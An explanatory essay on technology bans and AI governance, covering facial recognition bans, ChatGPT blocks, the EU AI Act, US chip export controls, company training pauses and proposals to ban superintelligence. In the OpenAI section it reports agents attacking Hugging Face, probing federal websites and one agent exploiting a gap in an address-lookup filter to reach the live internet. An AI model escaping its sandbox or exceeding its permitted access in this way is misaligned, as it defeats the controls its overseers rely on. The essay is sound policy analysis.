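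New Orleans has the worst record of evasion. The city council banned facial recognition in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that police had been using it despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance* (2020). In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let officers request searches when investigating such crimes, Police Magazine (2022) reported. A judge was supposed to approve each request, but the council dropped that requirement two weeks later because the judges wanted to know more about the technology first, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

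Police then broke the looser rule too. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former officer, had more than 200 facial recognition cameras around the city and sent police live alerts when one matched a face to a watch list. Agaro (2025), writing for the privacy group EPIC, calls this a clear violation of the 2022 ordinance, which allowed searches only in specific cases. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, says the police kept the system secret for two years and that it played a role in dozens of arrests.

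New Orleans police stopped taking Project NOLA's facial recognition alerts in spring 2025, although ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that the group's cameras still helped search for ten men who escaped from jail that May. The sponsor of a council proposal to legalize the live system withdrew it in August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Project NOLA's founder told Michigan Public (2025) that he had been open about facial recognition from the start.

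In New Orleans, police kept using facial recognition under both a full ban and a partial one. Outsiders cannot detect a search on a police computer, and the violations became public only through journalists, as He Jiankui's embryo editing did. It is harder to say whether bans have reduced harm, because there are too few known wrongful arrests based on facial recognition to compare cities with and without a ban.

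### Two short bans on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train ChatGPT, had not told people about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked access from Italy.

In April the authority said it would lift the order if OpenAI explained how it used personal data, let people object to their data being used in training, gave them a way to correct or delete false statements about themselves, and asked users to confirm their age. OpenAI met enough of these conditions for ChatGPT to return on 28 April, with a stricter age check to follow.

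Italians soon found ways around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. The order therefore did little to stop Italians from using ChatGPT, but it was meant to change how OpenAI handled data, and OpenAI did make changes.

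New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 because it worried about cheating, harm to learning and wrong answers. Pupils could still use it on their phones or at home. The schools chancellor, David Banks, ended the block on 18 May after talking to teachers and technology companies. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential.

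New York officials lifted their block on ChatGPT in May without setting any conditions, though the product was much the same as in January. They had changed their minds about a block that had never kept pupils away from it. Italy had more influence because OpenAI wanted Italian customers. When the same Italian authority questioned the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but could not count on the cooperation it had received from OpenAI.

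### What the EU AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act has the widest set of bans now in force. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did
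- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement

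The last ban has exceptions that cover much of what police say they need. Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or another specific threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. San Francisco's ban has no such exceptions, and New Orleans dropped its plan to require a judge's approval.

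A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. Governments decide how far they can fine their own public bodies, so the penalty for unlawful police use may be much weaker.

The penalties took effect in August 2025, six months after the bans. Many countries missed the deadline that month for appointing enforcement authorities. As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have fined anyone under Article 5.

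That could mean that companies are obeying, that regulators are slow, or that few companies wanted to do these things in the first place. Some evidence supports the last explanation. For example, Microsoft said in 2022 that it would withdraw the part of its face analysis service that inferred emotions, well before the law required it.

The ban on collecting facial images is a better test, because one company's business depends on collecting them. Clearview AI, an American firm, has built a database of billions of photographs from the internet and sells searches of it to police. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands had already fined it more than €90 million under older privacy law. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU and that the law does not apply to it. The new ban carries higher fines, but it will not change much if regulators cannot make the company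 pay.

The EU has also extended its bans. In early 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. In May negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to ban AI systems that make such images without consent, or that make child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. Almost nobody defends these uses, and the same package gave companies more time to meet the AI Act's costlier requirements for high-risk systems, which are lawful but regulated.

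### Chips for China

The United States restricts who can get AI chips, an input needed to build and run AI systems. On 7 October 2022 it began requiring licences to export the most powerful of these chips to China, and it normally refused them. Officials wanted to slow China's military use of AI and keep an American lead.

The first rule had a loophole because it applied only to chips that exceeded both of two limits, one on processing power and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia, the main supplier, slowed the connection on its best chips but kept their processing power, and sold these versions to China as the A800 and H800. A year later the government dropped the limit on connection speed, so both chips needed licences. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less processing power but is good at running trained models.

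| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | required licences for the most powerful AI chips |
| October 2023 | extended the controls to the A800 and H800 |
| January 2025 | announced licensing for most of the world, to start in May |
| April 2025 | required licences for the H20 |
| May 2025 | dropped the worldwide rule before it took effect |
| July–August 2025 | allowed H20 sales again, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
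| December 2025–January 2026 | allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with a 25 per cent cut for the government |

The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Sales need case-by-case approval, and Nvidia may ship to China at most half as many as it sells in the United States. China discouraged companies from buying the H20 and at first held up H200 shipments, because it wants to build its own chip industry. Nvidia had argued all along that the controls would help its Chinese competitors.

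Smuggling has been extensive. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on scattered reports and court cases. On 8 December 2025 prosecutors announced a case against a network accused of trying to export $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The same day, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in south-east Asia.

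Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips, which should make a ban easier to enforce, but it sells through server makers and distributors, and any of their customers can resell the chips. Chinese firms can also rent computing power in other countries, often lawfully.

The controls have still had an effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In June 2025 the official in charge of the controls told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year, whereas Nvidia was making millions.

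It is much less clear how far the controls have slowed Chinese AI. DeepSeek trained the model behind its January 2025 breakthrough on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell until the loophole closed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The lead might have been smaller without the controls, or shortages may have pushed Chinese engineers to find efficient methods sooner. Nobody can separate these effects with much confidence. Amodei still wants the United States to keep the controls.

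### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026 after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Its second reason was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might cross its threshold for critical cybersecurity risk.

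A larger pause followed in September. OpenAI was training an agent to search a stored copy of the web, and the agent was not supposed to have access to the live internet. On 20 September it found a gap in the filter on website address lookups and used it to reach a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

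OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and having testers attack the system again. Work resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI announced the wider pause only on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had also acted unexpectedly on federal government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

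According to OpenAI, the activity stopped for up to 11 days and the company fixed a specific fault. This was more like an airline grounding its planes for a repair than a society giving up a technology. But OpenAI itself decided when its conditions had been met, and outsiders had little way to check. Earlier that month, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc slowdowns.

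### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision.

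Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety projects. Its existing models stayed on sale.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's model gives a median effect of two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Each week of delay would therefore postpone dangerous AI by half a day or less.

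The main reason is that Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep using existing models to look for better methods and test them in smaller experiments. When the large run starts in January, they can presumably apply what they have learned since November, so the company makes up most of the lost time.

The same model gives a larger effect for another step Anthropic is trying, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.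 The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model, although researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These numbers come from a model of something that has never happened, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the estimates for waiting periods are. The comparison between the two measures is more useful than either figure, and it suggests that restricting research would slow AI more than restricting one large training run.

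Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since the delay may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead over a competitor and still make almost no difference to when the world gets dangerous AI. It could also reduce the risk without slowing development much, if the model that Anthropic starts training in January is safer and harder to steal, but nobody can judge that yet.

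Anthropic has said that a real pause would require all the leading labs to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic's own delay did not meet this standard. Unlike the biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974, the company acted alone, and outsiders learned of the delay only after it had begun.

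*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Robert Kehoe and DuPont made similar promises about leaded petrol and CFCs, then resisted restrictions for years. Anthropic has at least delayed a model before anyone proved harm, but it would still decide for itself whether to keep its promise.

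## Proposals to pause AI or ban superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to pause their own work in 2026 and when to resume it. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and legislators have instead proposed halts that would bind every company, and in some cases every country. The earliest proposal was for six months, but most of the later ones have no fixed end date.

### From an open letter to a draft treaty

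The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check. If companies refused to stop, it wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, quoted that line three years later. More than 1,000 people signed the letter at first, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

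A footnote listed four precedents: human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous. Their record is mixed. The scientist He Jiankui broke the rule on inheritable changes in 2018, and the United States stopped funding some gain-of-function research in 2014 but resumed in 2017. Unlike ChatGPT by then, none of the four was a product with millions of customers.

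No leading company stopped, and Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, that same month. The letter gave no way to measure whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought it asked for far too little, and in *Time* he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.

In March 2025, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed more precise limits. His essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes capping the computation used to train a model at 10^27 operations, and also capping the speed at which anyone may run a model. It would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Aguirre wants companies to build narrower or less independent tools instead. A cap on computing resembles the control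 of enriched uranium, since both restrict an expensive input that few suppliers can make.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which followed in October 2025, is about thirty words long and cites no precedents. Its signatories included Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Its brevity probably made it easier for people who agree on little else to sign. But it set no technical limit, so a government that wanted to adopt it would have had to work out almost all the details.

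Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI tried to work it out in their November 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence, discussed earlier. The United States and China would lead the treaty. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's ceiling, and monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft borrows from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which have declarations and inspections, but does not draw on the precedent of cloning.

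On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is a smaller request than a halt, because it leaves open when to use the tools. But the employees were asking for something that would slow their own work, which few signatories in 2023 were doing.

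### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a much stricter bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence and systems that show signs of leading to it, and pause work on other advanced AI. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already announced a moratorium on AI data centres.

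*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would classify a system as superintelligence if it outperformed people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

A small change in the first definition would greatly change what the bill bans. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of their plans, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. News reports on the bill as introduced mention only systems that exceed human performance. A system that matches it is roughly what most researchers mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman,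 said might count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the "match" wording, continuing to sell Astra could therefore have been a crime.

The second ban covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six, according to the libertarian magazine Reason, and a system needs only one of them to be illegal. They include the ability to:

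- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies make most chemical precursors under supervision because the precursors also have ordinary uses. The bill has no such exception and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a listed trait, even inside a company. Yet the capabilities that let a model speed up AI research may be much the same as those that let it speed up drug research.

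The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and GPT-4 had probably passed it by 2023. The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

That condition is odd because it depends on hiring and paperwork rather than on whether AI has become safer. A president who disliked the new department could leave posts empty, but that would prolong a pause he presumably also disliked. A president who wanted to end the pause could fill the posts and issue weak rules. The ban on precursor traits would remain either way, so it could end up restricting companies more than the pause does.

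After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

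People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are always built deliberately, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training and testing it. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer who ignored an obvious risk could go to prison without intending to build anything forbidden.

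The United States would seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence through international agreements, export controls and coordination with allies. Casar cites Cold War arms agreements as a precedent in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*.

### Would it outlaw systems already in use?

Reason argues that it would, and its best evidence is what the sponsors said when they introduced the bill: that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the sponsors' own list of forbidden traits. The magazine also cites the evaluation group METR, which estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. It is debatable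 whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, without a qualifier.

Casar has given a partial answer, telling reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. The pause does leave smaller systems alone, but the objection concerns the ban on precursor traits, which has no exception for models released before the law. The sponsors' summary suggests a better reply, since a department that supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities could presumably let companies alter an existing model and keep it. But nobody yet knows how to remove such a capability reliably without damaging useful ones, and possessing the model would be illegal until the company managed to do so.

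The sponsors may intend to cover some of today's models. Senator Bernie Sanders's office quoted Casar as saying that companies had already built models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". If that is the aim, the bill would recall existing products as well as ban future ones, and presenting it that way would be fairer to voters.

In November Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a narrower "skinny bill" on this might attract Republicans in the next Congress. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. Drafters would still have to distinguish a model that improves itself from one that helps an engineer write code, and AI companies now use models for both.

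### Where the bills stand

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

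Some people who want strict AI regulation have declined to support the Sanders-Casar bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the United States needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) nevertheless opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and applies to only one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

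In September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that Britain had a bill with the same aim. The bill had not become law by early December either.

### Amodei's alternative

Dario Amodei's November plan would let AI development continue under supervision. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block a training run that looks too dangerous. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

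Amodei rejects a general pause, so the proposal is best understood as a licensing scheme with a built-in delay. The delay would probably be modest. Gould and Bostock, whose estimates for Anthropic's 14-day wait are given above, calculated that a 60-day wait would put off superintelligence by 126 days. The power to block a training run could matter much more, but only if officials were willing to use it against companies that the government also wants to beat China.

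### Arguments for and against

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the 2023 letter appeared, has compared such restrictions to banning jet engines in 1920. Nobody had built a jet engine then, so officials could not have known what rules would make one safe. He is right that rules written too early tend to restrict the wrong thing. The American ban on supersonic flight, for example, limited speed when the problem was noise.

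Supporters of a ban reply that engineers made jets safe by studying crashes, and that a first accident with superintelligence might leave nobody to study it. Biologists made the same argument when they asked colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet either. The reply depends on how likely such an accident is, and researchers disagree widely about that. LeCun's comparison also depends on superintelligence being far off, which was easier to believe in 2023 than after a company's president said his latest model might be AGI.

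Another objection is that a ban would give up too many benefits. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, says more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower the cost of living. Casar's answer that most AI would stay legal covers existing tools below the limits, but it is less convincing for a future medical system that depends on a frontier model. The people harmed by restraint are also different from the people it helps, as they were when regulators held up trials that might have brought covid vaccines sooner. A patient whom a banned system might have cured gains nothing from the ban if the catastrophe would not have happened anyway. Supporters can answer only that the catastrophe might be large enough to outweigh many such losses, so the disagreement again depends on how probable it is.

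David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company wants rules that would keep out competitors. The charge is plausible because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up cannot, and because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. But the plan mainly burdens companies that train the most powerful models, and most start-ups don't train them.

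Other bans suggest that a motive like this is a poor test of a rule. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, and large refiners defended the lead limits partly because smaller rivals would struggle to meet them, yet both rules reduced harm. It is more useful to ask who writes the details. Casar criticizes the industry from the opposite side, saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

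The most influential objection in Washington is that China would overtake the United States. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Many of the people who would have to stop say they object mainly to stopping alone. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, though by November he was calling a pause infeasible. Scher and colleagues try to meet this condition by including China from the start. A treaty could also set a threshold of the kind Scott Barrett recommends, taking effect only once the United States and China had both ratified it.

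The Sanders–Casar bill doesn't meet it, because its pause would start at once, whether or not China had agreed to anything. American models may be only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The government would have to set up a cabinet department and write rules within that time, whereas EPA spent ten years on its first asbestos rule. Casar acknowledges that people in the industry have raised this concern. The Cold War agreements he cites as precedent don't help his case much, since most of them bound both sides from the first day. President Nixon did give up germ weapons unilaterally, but the United States had nuclear weapons to fall back on.

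None of this rules out an American pause if the country's own AI is the main danger. Who builds superintelligence first matters greatly to someone who thinks the builder would control it, but someone who thinks it would escape anybody's control has little reason to care and would accept a shrinking American lead. Much of the argument about China is a disagreement over whether the builder would have that control.

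### How would a pause end?

A government may hesitate to sign a pause if it can't see how to get out of it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in older agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol. None of them sets criteria that would void the whole treaty once met. They mostly cover what happens when one member wants to leave.

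The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the battleships of five powers from the 1920s, perhaps comes closest to setting a condition for lifting its limits. Any member could end it for all five by giving notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. But this provision allowed for a member changing its mind, and did not specify the conditions under which the limits would no longer be needed.

The older treaties lacked such criteria because nobody expected nerve gas to become safe. Supporters of an AI pause, however, often expect safe development to become possible, and most want AI's benefits eventually. So they need something like the biologists' 1974 arrangement, in which a conference would decide when gene splicing could resume.

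Finke imagines a treaty among China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power used to train a model and raises the cap in steps. No member could switch off another's computers, so each would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Such a cap would slow AI but not stop it, because better data and methods would still improve models below the limit. Scher's draft restricts some research partly for this reason.

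Finke judges each possible condition for raising the cap on four qualities, in order of importance:

- accuracy: whether it tracks the real danger, even when companies try to game it
- sovereignty: whether governments keep enough freedom to be willing to join
- verifiability: whether everyone can tell that someone has met it
- precedent: whether earlier treaties have used it successfully

A fixed term has good precedent, and anyone can verify when it ends. The members can then vote on whether to extend it. But the end date isn't tied to the danger. Companies that expect the cap to lapse can spend the last months preparing enormous training runs, and everyone who wants it lifted knows when to lobby.

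Expert judgement could track the danger better. Under Scher's draft, restrictions would stay in place until there is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Members could appoint a council to decide this, but they would first have to agree on what question it should answer. A government worried about unemployment and one worried about extinction might disagree, and neither would like handing the decision to scientists. Finke considers giving the council a list of specific technical problems instead, such as proving mathematically that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs. Solutions to these would be easier to check, but the list might leave out the important problem.

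To protect their sovereignty, members could withdraw on notice if extraordinary events threatened them, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. Finke suggests four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could resume in time to stay ahead. Four months is shorter than roughly 70 per cent of the notice periods in 86 agreements that other researchers compared.

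The landmine treaty's drafters took almost the opposite view and kept members bound in wartime. Finke's clause would let members leave just when they felt most threatened. It would make joining easier, but one exit could lead to others, since every remaining member would face an unrestricted competitor.

Finke recommends a combination in which members would accept the cap for a fixed period while a new organization, founded at the start, worked out the conditions for safe development. Members could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. It seems sensible to postpone the hardest decision until people know more, but governments would be agreeing to conditions that nobody had written yet.

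Finke's four qualities also help to compare the existing proposals.

| Proposal | What would end the halt |
|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | at least six months passing |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support |
| Scher's draft treaty, 2025 | an established consensus that alignment methods work |
| Sanders–Casar pause, 2026 | a fully staffed department with clear rules |
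| Sanders–Casar ban, 2026 | a new act of Congress |

The letter and the Sanders–Casar pause have endings that anyone could check, but those endings need not coincide with a fall in the danger. The Statement and Scher's draft tie their endings to the danger itself, but leave room for years of argument about whether scientists agree. The permanent ban tracks the danger least well, since it would stay in force even if somebody found a safe way to build superintelligence. A later Congress could still repeal it by majority vote if the president agreed and the repeal got past the Senate's filibuster. Parliaments in Sweden and Belgium similarly reversed nuclear phase-outs that had been meant to be final.

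## How AI compares with the technologies that were banned

Any proposal to halt AI has to define what it forbids. This was easy for leaded petrol, because a laboratory can measure the lead in a sample. A ban on superintelligence would depend on what a system can do, and developers may not know that until they have built it.

### Measuring what is banned

Regulators therefore look for something they can measure sooner, and most proposals use training compute. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) defend compute as an indirect but objective sign of risk that officials can apply early. They argue that tests for dangerous abilities cannot be the main limit, because nobody can test for a danger they have not thought of.

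In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. They would not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three older Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone would not have distinguished between them.

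Anthropic would rather combine several kinds of evidence: what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI already does. This measures the danger more directly, but it takes judgement, and nobody can test a model until it has been built.

Training compute is a proxy for what people worry about in AI, as speed was for sonic booms, and it becomes a less reliable proxy every year.

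### How a fixed cap on computing weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of capability and estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year.

Suppose governments cap training runs at 10^26 operations. After a year, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 6 × 10^26 operations when the cap began. After two years, it achieves what would have taken 36 times the cap, or 3.6 × 10^27 operations. To hold capability constant over those two years, governments would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10^24, one thirty-sixth of its original level.

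| Years since the cap began | What a run of 10^26 would first have taken | Cap that holds capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A cap also becomes harder to police as it is lowered. If an Nvidia H100 chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 2.8 × 10^24 operations needs only about 800 chips over the same period, and these are much easier to hide.

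The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on data from just three families of models. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold a year, so over two years the cap would weaken by anywhere from nothing to 2,500-fold. Earlier research makes zero gain look unlikely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed for one image recognition result fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

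A cap might work better than the table suggests, because some improvements bring large gains only in very large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Developers who had to stay below a cap would miss some of these gains. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues left out models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation that is another way to get more out of a limited run.

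A cap of 10^26 FLOPs on training compute may already be too loose. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with less, including some that set new performance records. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, so the recommendation is hard to dismiss as self-serving.

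*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26. This is fair, but efficiency gains would soon bring those abilities under the cap.

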